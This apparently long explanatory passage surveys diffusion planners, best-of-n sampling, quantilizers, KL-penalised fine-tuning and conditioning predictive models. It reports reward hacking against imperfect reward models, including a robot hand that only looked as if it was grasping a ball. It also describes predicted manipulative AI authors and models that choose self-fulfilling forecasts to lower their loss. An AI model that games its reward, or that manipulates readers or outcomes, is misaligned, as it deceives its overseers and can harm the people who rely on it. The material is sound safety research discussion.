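| Walking and running | 77.5 | 78.9 (Trajectory Transformer) |

The mazes gave a reward only at the goal, which could be hundreds of steps away. Scores were scaled so that a reference controller got 100. A conventional planner that tried random variations of its action sequences scored only 16.2 with a fixed goal, even though it had the exact dynamics. The value-based method IQL did much worse when the goal kept changing, while Diffuser needed no retraining for new goals.

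One network trained on 10,000 demonstrations handled three block-stacking tasks: building a tall tower, building one in a given order, and rearranging blocks to match a pattern. Only the guidance changed between tasks. On walking and running, where the goal was always the same, Diffuser had no advantage over earlier methods.

### Decision Diffuser

In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) changed what the network generates and how it receives the goal. Their Decision Diffuser generates only states, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions, because they reasoned that motor commands change too abruptly to denoise well. In a block-pushing task with abruptly changing commands, Decision Diffuser succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for a version that also generated actions. With smoother commands,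 the two versions performed almost equally well.

It also has no separate return estimator. Following *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), the network receives each trajectory's return as a label, but the training program hides the label a quarter of the time. One network thus learns to predict the noise with and without the label, and the sampler uses

noise = noise(no label) + ω × ( noise(label) − noise(no label) )

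By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets corresponds to the gradient of log p(label | τ), so the sampler targets p(τ) × p(label | τ)^ω. Setting ω to 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Ajay and colleagues conditioned on the highest return and used values of ω from 1.2 to 1.8, which give the label more weight than ordinary conditioning does. They also halved the variance of the fresh noise, which produced good plans more consistently.

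Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on walking and running tasks. On kitchen tasks for a robot arm, it averaged 61, compared with 51.2 for CQL. It could also combine goals by adding together, for each goal, the difference between the noise it predicted with and without that goal. After training on paths that ended either inside a large circle or outside a small one, it generated paths ending between the two circles 91.3 per cent of the time.

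### Why guidance only approximates conditioning

The derivation of guidance needs the slope of the right function at every noise level, and Diffuser's return estimator learns a different one. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the exact function is

log( average of exp(J) over the finished plans that the noisy plan could become )

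A network trained with squared error instead learns the average of J. The two quantities are equal when no noise is left, but by then most of the plan is already determined.

In the toll-road example, suppose a half-denoised plan already shows the road but not the lane. The exact function gives the toll road a value of −1.64, as backward messages do, so the driver should take it with probability 0.80. The estimator averages the two lanes' returns of −1 and −4 to get −2.5, which lowers the probability to 0.62. This value is too low because it weights the lanes equally, although later guidance would mostly steer the plan away from the bad lane.

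Lu, Chen and colleagues also give a training method that learns the exact function, given unlimited data and a large enough network. The method compares several noisy examples at once and weights them by the exponentials of their true scores. They applied it to single actions rather than whole plans. The problem may be worse for plans. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) shows that for some noisy plans, the error in the slope grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of entries in the table.

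The estimator can also be badly wrong about plans unlike any in the data. A learned value function may give a high score to an action that nobody tried, and an agent that never acts during training cannot discover the mistake. Ajay and colleagues gave this as a reason not to use a value function. Janner and colleagues built Diffuser partly because conventional planners exploit errors in a learned dynamics model, but strong guidance can exploit errors in the return estimator in much the same way.

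### Plans that cannot happen

Errors in guidance can produce routes that pass through walls. Even without guidance, Diffuser's plans may violate the laws of motion. *DDAT* (2025) explains that the network learns from its data which states can follow which, but has no dynamics model to enforce this. A planner that generates only actions avoids this problem, because any states that result from taking those actions are possible.

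Lee and Choi instead correct the plan during sampling. At each step, their method finds the recorded trajectories most similar to the emerging plan, adds as much noise to them as the plan has, and removes any part of the plan that lies outside the main directions in which they vary. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, this raised the average score from 13.3 to 34.2 for Diffuser and from 55.3 to 86.7 for a two-level planner that first generates intermediate goals. The large gains suggest that impossible plans were a main cause of failure in those mazes.

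Guidance meant to make a robot safer can cause the same problem. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) describes plans that avoid every obstacle but require movements the robot cannot make. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) adds a second source of guidance, based on a learned model of how states follow one another, which brings back the separate world model that Diffuser was designed to do without.

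### Choosing among unguided plans

An engineer can also sample many plans without guidance and use a value estimator to pick the best. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, compared this method with both kinds of guidance, using more than 6,000 diffusion models. Selection did best overall, and classifier-free guidance was slightly ahead only on the kitchen tasks. They suggest that the result depends on the data. The maze datasets contain many near-optimal trajectories, so a batch of unguided samples probably includes a good one, whereas most of the kitchen data are mediocre. Selection also doesn't alter the plans the network generates, so errors in the value estimator can do less harm.

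Diffusion Veteran, the planner built from these findings, uses selection, an inverse dynamics model, a transformer, and plans that skip several time steps between states. The table compares it with Diffuser and with the best *diffusion policy* in each domain. A diffusion policy generates only the next action and relies on learned values to account for later rewards.

| Domain | Diffuser | Best diffusion policy | Diffusion Veteran |
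|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 119.5 | 159.8 | 163.6 |
| AntMaze | 13.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Kitchen | 54.1 | 66.6 | 83.8 |

Explicit plans clearly helped in the kitchen tasks but made very little difference in the mazes, and diffusion policies did better at walking and running. Good performance in a maze is therefore weak evidence that a system needs to generate a plan when it acts. Later systems combine guidance and selection. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, generates several guided plans, picks the one with the highest predicted return, and repeats the process after every action.

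### Searching during denoising

Selection fails when complete good plans are too rare. If a route has five stretches and the sampler gets each one right with probability 0.3, only about one plan in 400 is right throughout. A search that could check each stretch before moving to the next would need, on average, about 17 attempts at single stretches.

Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning*, built such a search. They divide a plan into stretches, in one case five stretches for 500 time steps, and denoise the early ones faster than the later ones. The search then repeats four steps:

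1. Follow the most promising branch of partly finished plans, with some preference for branches it has rarely tried.
2. Add a stretch, choosing how strongly to guide it. Weak guidance explores and strong guidance heads for the goal.
3. Finish the rest of the plan roughly, by skipping most of the denoising steps, and score the result.
4. Use the score to update the estimated value of every earlier stretch on that branch.

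In the largest mazes, this method reached the goal 100 per cent of the time with a simple point robot and 94 per cent with the four-legged one. Diffuser never did. Picking the best of many random samples, with about the same number of denoising steps, succeeded 4 per cent of the time with either robot. Yoon and colleagues also tested the order of denoising and the tree search separately, with the point robot in the largest maze:

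| | Without tree search | With tree search |
|---|---|---|
| All stretches at the same rate | 8% | 18% |
| Early stretches first | 34% | 100% |

The search needs both parts, probably because it can't evaluate a first stretch that is still mostly noise. It is also slow. In a smaller maze, a search over five stretches took 65 seconds, while undivided plans took 11 seconds and succeeded 80 per cent of the time. A follow-up, *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025), reports a hundredfold speedup from searching in parallel over sparser plans. The robot must also be able to carry out the plan. With four cubes to move, the method failed every time with the original low-level controller and succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts after Yoon and colleagues replaced it.

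Researchers in 2026 have mostly worked on planning long routes from data that contain only short pieces of them. *Plan First, Diffuse Later* (2026) uses a graph of the maze to choose waypoints before running the diffusion model, and improves most on the largest mazes. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) discards poor candidates during denoising, which takes 10 to 12 times as much computing time as simply joining pieces. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates intermediate goals. With the four-legged robot in the largest maze, its planner reached the goal in 69 to 77 per cent of attempts, compared with at most 23 per cent for three earlier two-level diffusion planners.

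Explicit search may not always be necessary. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) coordinates the random noise from which neighbouring pieces of a plan start, so that they are more likely to agree where they overlap. This method achieved the best or equal best results on most of the maze and ball-moving tasks tested, without search or retraining.

### Chance inside the plan

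Diffuser generates the environment's responses along with the agent's actions, and guidance shifts both. In the two-action example, exact guidance would therefore overestimate the chance of good luck as much as plain conditioning does, and the agent would choose the gamble with probability 0.85.

Diffuser's inexact guidance may reduce the problem. If the choice becomes visible in the noisy plan before the payoff does, the return estimator scores the gamble at its average return of −0.4, and the probability of gambling falls to 0.20, the same as with fixed dynamics. If both become visible together, the probability stays at 0.85. Decision Diffuser lacks this protection. Conditioned on a return of 5, it would generate the winning state, and its inverse dynamics model would correctly identify gambling as the action that leads there. Replanning doesn't help, because the agent has already gambled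 by the time it observes the result.

Ajay and colleagues tested the effect of chance by replacing some of the robot's actions with random ones in the block-pushing task:

| Share of random actions | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| 5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| 10% | 53.2% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| 15% | 41.3% | 41.6% | 42.2% |

They attribute Decision Diffuser's decline to its inability to tell good actions from good luck. But CQL, which averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes, also lost 31 points, so much of the decline must come from the task becoming harder. The better evidence for their explanation is that Decision Diffuser lost its whole lead. The test doesn't offer the robot a gamble that can turn out very well but is worse on average, so it can't show how badly either planner would do when faced with one.

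### Which part is the planner?

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists planners, policies and world models as separate uses of diffusion in reinforcement learning. Diffuser is hard to assign to one of these categories, because the same network produces ordinary behaviour without guidance and goal-directed plans when guided.

Diffuser gets some of its planning from the training data. In the tall-tower task, Janner and colleagues used no guidance, and Diffuser scored 58.7, about as high as its best score on the guided tasks. The demonstrations came from a conventional planning program that built towers, so a typical sample was already a plan for building one. For an unfamiliar arrangement, the network supplied movements that were likely to work, and the guidance supplied the goal.

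Janner and colleagues also tried using the trained network only as a dynamics model inside a conventional planner. This did no better than random, and they concluded that Diffuser works because it learns to model and plan together. Another possible reason for the failure is that a conventional planner tries many action sequences unlike any in the training data, and the network has learned little about them. Either way, the network is not a world model that works with every planner.

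Even the step from a planned state to an action depends on past behaviour, because an inverse dynamics model weights each action by the behaviour prior, as relabelled imitation does. *DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) replaces that prior with a policy trained to choose valuable actions. The system achieves the best results on long-distance navigation and competitive results on walking and running.

The planner, meaning the procedure that turns a goal into actions, is therefore the network together with the sampler and whatever introduces the goal. Each part's contribution varies. In the largest maze, tree search raised the success rate from 34 to 100 per cent, so much of the planning there took place outside the network. In the simpler mazes, the program planned a route to a chosen place in the same way that it predicted where an agent might wander, except that it overwrote the last state in the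 table.

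## Best-of-n sampling, quantilizers and the measurement of optimization

Diffusion Veteran plans by generating many candidates and keeping the best. An engineer can do the same with any predictor that produces samples, given a way to score them. Selecting this way shifts outcomes away from the behaviour prior, and the *optimization pressure* is the size of that shift in bits. This measure can be used to compare a filter, a quantilizer and a fine-tuned model on one scale, but it is a poor guide to how much computation the selection takes or how safe its results are.

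### Optimization in bits

Suppose an event has probability p under the behaviour prior. Conditioning on it multiplies the probability of every remaining outcome by 1/p, so

D(conditioned ‖ prior) = log(1/p)

A one-in-1,024 event therefore costs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, whatever the event is. Conditioning is also the cheapest way to guarantee it. If another distribution q always produces the event, then

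D(q ‖ prior) = log(1/p) + D(q ‖ conditioned)

and the last term is never negative. (In the chi-squared divergence that Russo uses, the same change measures 1/p − 1, or 1,023.)

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a closely related measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If *p* is the share of possible outcomes that the optimizer's preferences rank at least as high as the actual outcome, the optimization power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. An outcome in the top 1/1,024 therefore scores at least 10 bits.

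Because this measure scores a single outcome, it also counts luck as optimization. A random draw from the prior scores 1.44 bits on average. In the two-action example with a uniform prior, a winning gamble scores 4.3 bits, because the prior produces a payoff of 5 only 5 per cent of the time. The safe payoff scores 0.9 bits. Yudkowsky also suggests rating a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is. This version correctly ranks the safe action above the gamble, with scores of 1 bit and 0.

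Readers of the original post objected that the measure ignores how many trials an optimizer needed. The objection applies equally to KL divergence.

### The best of n samples

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n samples from the prior and keeps the one with the highest score. With language models, the score usually comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

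To find the divergence, replace each sample by its rank t, the fraction of the prior that scores lower. If there are no ties, the rank of a random sample is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n samples ranks below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ, so its density is n × tⁿ⁻¹. The prior's density is 1 everywhere. The divergence is therefore

D = average of log(n × tⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) × average of log t = log n − (n − 1)/n

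since log t averages −1/n for the best sample. For n = 1,024 this is 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits. Conditioning on the top 1/1,024 costs more, 10 bits, because it never misses. Best-of-1,024 misses that top slice 37 per cent of the time, when none of its samples falls there.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes a continuous range of ranks, but a real model can produce the same answer twice. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the score favours "yes". The best of 1,024 samples is almost certain to be "yes", which is a move of 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.6. The move cannot exceed 1 bit however many samples are drawn, but the formula's value grows without limit.

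Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats if no answer has a probability above δ. With n = 1,024 and δ of one in a billion, the bound is about 0.002 nats. This limit on probability usually holds for long texts but not for one-word answers.

### The cost of waiting for success

Plain *rejection sampling* draws from the prior until a sample meets the condition, then returns it. This takes 1/p tries on average, so each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries. Ten bits take about a thousand tries, 20 bits a million and 40 bits a trillion. A good predictor plus a filter is a planner in principle, but when success is sufficiently rare, it would take too many tries to be practical.

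Reducing the computation requires some form of search. Tree search for diffusion plans checks each stretch of a route before adding the next. Repeated training is also a form of search. Suppose an engineer keeps the best half of a model's samples, trains the model to imitate them, and does this ten times. If the imitation is exact, the final model produces only outcomes from the top 1/1,024 of the original prior, although no round discarded more than half its samples. Rejection sampling would produce the same 10-bit shift but require a very different amount of computation.

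### Quantilizers

Selecting more strongly for a high score can also select for harms that the score doesn't measure. For example, an agent told only to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that limits this risk. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. That distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. With q = 1 the agent imitates the distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximizer.

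The safety guarantee has a short proof. A quantilizer conditions on an event of probability q, so it never raises an action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. If harm(a) is the expected harm from action a, and is never negative, then

Σ quantilizer(a) × harm(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ prior(a) × harm(a)

If a disaster happens once in a million decisions under the prior, it happens at most once in 10,000 under a quantilizer with q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are dangerous.

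Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a policy raised some action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, the guarantee would fail if that action were the harmful one. The policy can therefore give each action a probability of at most prior(a)/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving each action its maximum probability, starting from the top of the ranking, until the total reaches 1.

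The same bound holds for best-of-n sampling, with n in place of 1/q. Best-of-n can choose an action only if it is among the n samples, which has probability at most n × prior(a). A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 6.6 bits from its prior. Another policy with the same divergence could make the one-in-a-million disaster happen 38 per cent of the time by concentrating the change on a single action.

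The guarantee is useful only if catastrophic actions are rare under the prior. If one in 100 of the prior's actions is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might take only catastrophic actions. An engineer who learns the prior from human behaviour has to assume that people rarely take harmful actions and that training hasn't added other dangerous ones.

Repeated use weakens the bound further. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each with probability 0.01 under the prior. Sampling from the prior would cause the disaster once in a million attempts on average, but a quantilizer that picks each action separately with q = 0.01 could take all three every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. This assumption fails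 when steps that are harmless on their own combine to cause a disaster.

Hard tasks are also a problem, because they need a very small q. Suppose the prior accomplishes a task with probability s and causes a disaster with probability h. A quantilizer that reliably accomplishes the task needs q no larger than about s, so the best available bound on the probability of disaster is about h/s. If h is one in a million, this bound is about one in 20,000 for a task that people manage one time in 50. But for a task that an ordinary person would manage once in a billion attempts, such as designing a new kind of engine, h/s is greater than 1, so the bound allows the disaster to be certain.

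### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Developers of language models usually go beyond filtering and change the model itself. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the language model to earn high rewards. With no other term in the objective, the best policy would be to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

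J(π) = average reward under π − β × D(π ‖ prior)

The best policy has an exact formula, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain:

π*(x) = prior(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here x is a whole text, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof uses the same identity that Levine uses for fixed dynamics, with β as the temperature. J(π) equals a constant minus β × D(π ‖ π*), so it is highest when π equals π*. Fine-tuning therefore approximates a Bayesian update in which the original model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence.

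Suppose the original model gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent, and B's reward is higher by 2. The update raises B's probability to 45 per cent with β = 1 and to 86 per cent with β = 0.5. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update.

Luck doesn't distort the update when the model is only writing text, because each token it chooses fully determines the next state. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to whole trajectories. If those trajectories include chance events, the update can again be too optimistic about luck.

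Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A developer can approximate the target either by training or by filtering samples. Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, and point to a method that gets comparable results by minimizing a different divergence, without maximizing reward. But the target can still be wrong, because even an exact Bayesian update gives a bad answer if the evidence is bad.

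### Optimizing an imperfect score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage an imperfect reward model does. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. It labelled the data for smaller proxy models, and the researchers optimized answers against the proxies while tracking the gold score. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

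gold score = d × (a − b × d), where d = √D

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The score rises until d = a/2b, then falls, and the whole gain is gone at d = a/b. The researchers fitted this curve to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, because a model can drift a long way in directions that don't affect the reward,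 and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

Those experiments used GPT-3 models and left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ:

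gain in true reward ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Once the divergence K, measured in nats, passes roughly log(pM), the data are no help in optimizing further. Here M is the number of comparisons people have made between answers, and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the limit by only about 6 nats.

They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best achievable gain. Log M fit almost as well, and for the smallest proxy they couldn't tell which fit better. The slow growth is therefore well supported, but there is weaker evidence that it follows the exact square root.

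Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking, so generating more candidates can produce a worse answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines hacking by a threshold beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and divergence keep rising. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by how often their answers win a comparison instead of by average reward. Ordinary best-of-n can still be hacked by this standard, but they give a simple variant and prove that it can't be.

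### A tiny divergence with a huge error

Even a very tight KL limit may fail if errors in the score can be extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true value plus error and examines how often large errors occur. The probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size in a *light-tailed* distribution such as the Gaussian, and more slowly in a *heavy-tailed* one.

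Suppose the error is larger than t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Given a cutoff t, a policy has probability 10/t of producing an answer whose error exceeds t. It leaves the relative probabilities of answers on each side of the cutoff unchanged.

| Cutoff t | Probability above cutoff: prior | Probability above cutoff: new policy | Divergence (nats) | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
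| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 |

The score rises by about 15 each time, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the error is unrelated to the true value, the answers are no better than before. With a Gaussian error of the same standard deviation, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.17.

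Kwa and colleagues prove that this construction works for every heavy-tailed distribution. But they also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

Such policies exist, but the construction does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and barely raise the average reward. A bounded reward prevents the problem. So does a quantilizer's cap on how much it can raise a text's probability, since the last row of the table requires a billionfold increase. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured probably has another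 cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent, so texts that exploit the reward model also tend to be bad.

### Rare successes and faulty measurements

Conditioning on a high score runs into the same trouble. Suppose the true value of an answer is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is perfect except for a bug that adds 10 points to one answer in 10,000, chosen at random. An engineer keeps only answers that score above a threshold:

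| Threshold | Optimization pressure (bits) | Share of kept answers that are genuine | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 | 99.6% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 93% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 12.9 | 24% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 0.3% | 0.01 |

Genuine answers above 5 occur about three times in 10 million, so nearly every answer that passes the highest threshold does so because of the bug. An improbable condition is often met through measurement error, because the error only has to be more common than real success. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the true value's, raising the threshold brings the average true value back to where it started.

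The measurement can be a person's judgment. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Similarly, a language model asked for a very improbable text can produce a continuation that fits the words of the request for the wrong reason.

In the two-action example, luck is also a measurement error, because one simulated payoff is a noisy measurement of an action's expected return. Suppose the agent simulates n trajectories from the uniform prior and takes the action that produced the highest payoff. Its true average return rises from 0.30 with one trajectory to 0.68 with four, then falls to 0.10 with 20 and −0.39 with 100. With 100 trajectories, the samples almost always include a winning gamble, so the agent almost always gambles.

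Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar but more alarming result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, just as stopping at four trajectories does here.

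Better measurement lets an engineer select more aggressively. In the example with the bug, adding a second scorer with its own independent bug would raise the share of answers above the threshold of 5 that are genuine from 0.3 per cent to 97 per cent. Two reward models trained on similar data are unlikely to be that independent, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models are substantially correlated.

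## Asking a language model to predict a desired future

An engineer who wants a rare text can describe it in a prompt and have a language model predict the continuation, instead of filtering many samples to find it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea. It treats a language model as a predictor of text that might appear in the world, and proposes getting useful work from the model by describing situations in which someone has already done that work. For example, the prompt might be the title of a future paper that solves a problem in AI safety, and the model would predict the rest of the paper.

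They expected such a predictor to be safer than an agent trained to pursue goals, because prediction is a simple objective and the authors it predicts could be human. The hard part is controlling which author the model predicts.

### A prompt as evidence

A language model learns about the world only through the process that collects its training text. Hubinger and colleagues compare this process to a camera. An engineer can therefore condition the model on a text's content but not on whether that content is true. Putting a news report of a discovery in the prompt raises the probability the model assigns to the discovery being real, but also the probability it assigns to the report being a hoax or part of a short story.

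In one test from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, GPT-3.5 received the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It generated a statement that no single solution exists, followed by general remarks. When the heading also described the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model generated the introduction to a report that supposedly presented a full solution.

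The change makes sense as an inference about who wrote the text. Suppose general articles outnumber research reports by 50 to 1 under the first heading, and the words "ARC Technical Report" are 200 times as common on research reports as on general articles. Adding those words would change the odds to 200 to 50, or 4 to 1 in favour of a research report. But a report that claims to solve a problem may not solve it, and Hubinger and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had got the model's best attempt. The model had also been fine-tuned, so this was not a clean test of a pure predictor.

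Future dates cause another problem. A model's training data contains no text from the future, so the model may treat a text dated 2050 as fiction written today. A version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. This is weak evidence, because the model also classified an article about snow in New York in July as authentic. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that an engineer could later ask for a text from a particular site and year.

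### When the likeliest author is an AI

The main hazard of the proposal is that the more impressive the requested text, the more likely its predicted author is a powerful AI system. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. If the predicted author is an AI with harmful aims, an accurate prediction will include whatever that AI would write to manipulate its readers. The prediction can be dangerous even if the predictor doesn't share those aims and is less capable than the AI it imitates, just as a person's best guess at what a malicious superintelligence would write would be dangerous advice.

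A forum post, *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, expresses the hazard with Bayes' rule. Let x be the probability that people would produce the requested text without a manipulative AI. If such an AI would make sure that the text appeared, then

odds of a manipulative AI, given the text = prior odds × 1/x

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a manipulative AI exists:

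| Chance that people would produce the text | Probability of a manipulative AI, given the text |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

The bad explanation only has to be more common than the good one, as with a faulty scorer. The figures depend heavily on assuming that the AI would anticipate the request. If it produced that text only 1 per cent of the time, the probability in the third row would fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

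GPT-3.5 showed a small hint of the effect. It ended an article about the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it. When it had to name the author at the top of the article instead, it named someone else. Its own text may have changed its prediction of the author, although fine-tuning may also have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

### Mitigations and objections

One mitigation is to describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely. The prompt could report a disaster that destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or a nuclear war that left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. But this can't lower the probability of a manipulative AI below the model's estimate that one already exists, since that AI could have faked such reports. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also considers training only on older text, which lowers the estimate but leaves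 less data. Removing all AI-written text from the training data might teach a model never to predict such text, but a capable AI could still influence what people write by persuading them.

An engineer can also ask for less at a time. With the same prior as in the table, if people would fulfil a request only once in 10,000 times, the answer has a 91 per cent chance of coming from a manipulative AI. If the engineer instead makes two separate requests for independent parts of the work, each of which people would fulfil once in 100 times, the chance that at least one answer comes from such an AI is only 17 per cent. But the engineer can't use the first answer in the second prompt, because a year of research that appears overnight is itself suspicious. Asking for more than the model can do adds risk without improving the answer, so the engineer should stop making requests more ambitious once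 the answers stop improving. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect any of these methods to work for tasks that no conceivable group of people could do.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* argues that the risk may still be worth taking. Suppose a safety plan would succeed 10 per cent of the time in reality, and the model gives a probability of 90 per cent to a world without a manipulative AI. If an engineer conditions on the plan's success, the chance that the resulting text comes from such a world is

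0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.47

Reading the predicted result would then be much better than carrying out the plan, if a genuine result always works and both estimates are right. If the model's probability of a world without a manipulative AI is below one half, reading the result is never better.

In the forum discussion, one commenter doubted that a language model infers hidden causes from a text. Hubinger and colleagues replied that they don't expect it to do so literally, and use the idea only to think about how a predictor might work. This weakens the case for both the promise and the hazard, because a model that relies on looser associations might not predict either the brilliant researcher or the manipulative AI.

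Another critic argued that the proposal is safer than ordinary training only if the engineer knows exactly which condition a prompt imposes. An engineer who keeps changing the prompt until the answers look good is selecting for good-looking answers, much as reinforcement learning does. The critic added that prompting alone gets less out of a model, so developers would have to wait for a larger and more dangerous one to do the same work. A defender replied that larger models were coming anyway and would have these problems whatever people used them for. The reply gives a good reason to study these problems, but it doesn't show that developers should rely on prompting.

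### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction can affect the event it describes. If investors ask a model for a share's price next year and it predicts a fall, they may sell and cause the price to fall.

More than one forecast can be accurate in such a case. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is 2 per cent. If the forecast is 99 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 99 per cent. Both forecasts are correct, but the usual training loss for predictors averages 0.098 nats for the first and 0.056 for the second, because the outcome is more certain under the second. A model that chose its forecast to minimize this loss would therefore publish the 99 per cent forecast, which would almost certainly cause the bank to fail.

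*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a model of this kind would favour predictable worlds, which are usually not good. Ordinary training neither encourages nor discourages this behaviour, because the model's predictions never influenced the text it learned from. How the model generalizes determines what it would do when its predictions have effects.

One remedy is to commit in advance to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain result, and then ask the model what would happen in that case. But other AI systems might still guess the forecast and react to it. Hubinger and colleagues think the prompt would probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI. Bengio and colleagues propose a disinterested predictor whose training is meant to avoid the same problem.

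### Treating its own words as evidence

Even a model that predicts other people's text perfectly can be a poor agent. One reason is that it can treat its own choices as evidence about things it never observed, as in the example of the prize and the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this error the *auto-suggestive delusion*. They also illustrate it with an imagined restaurant chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the dish is tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers.

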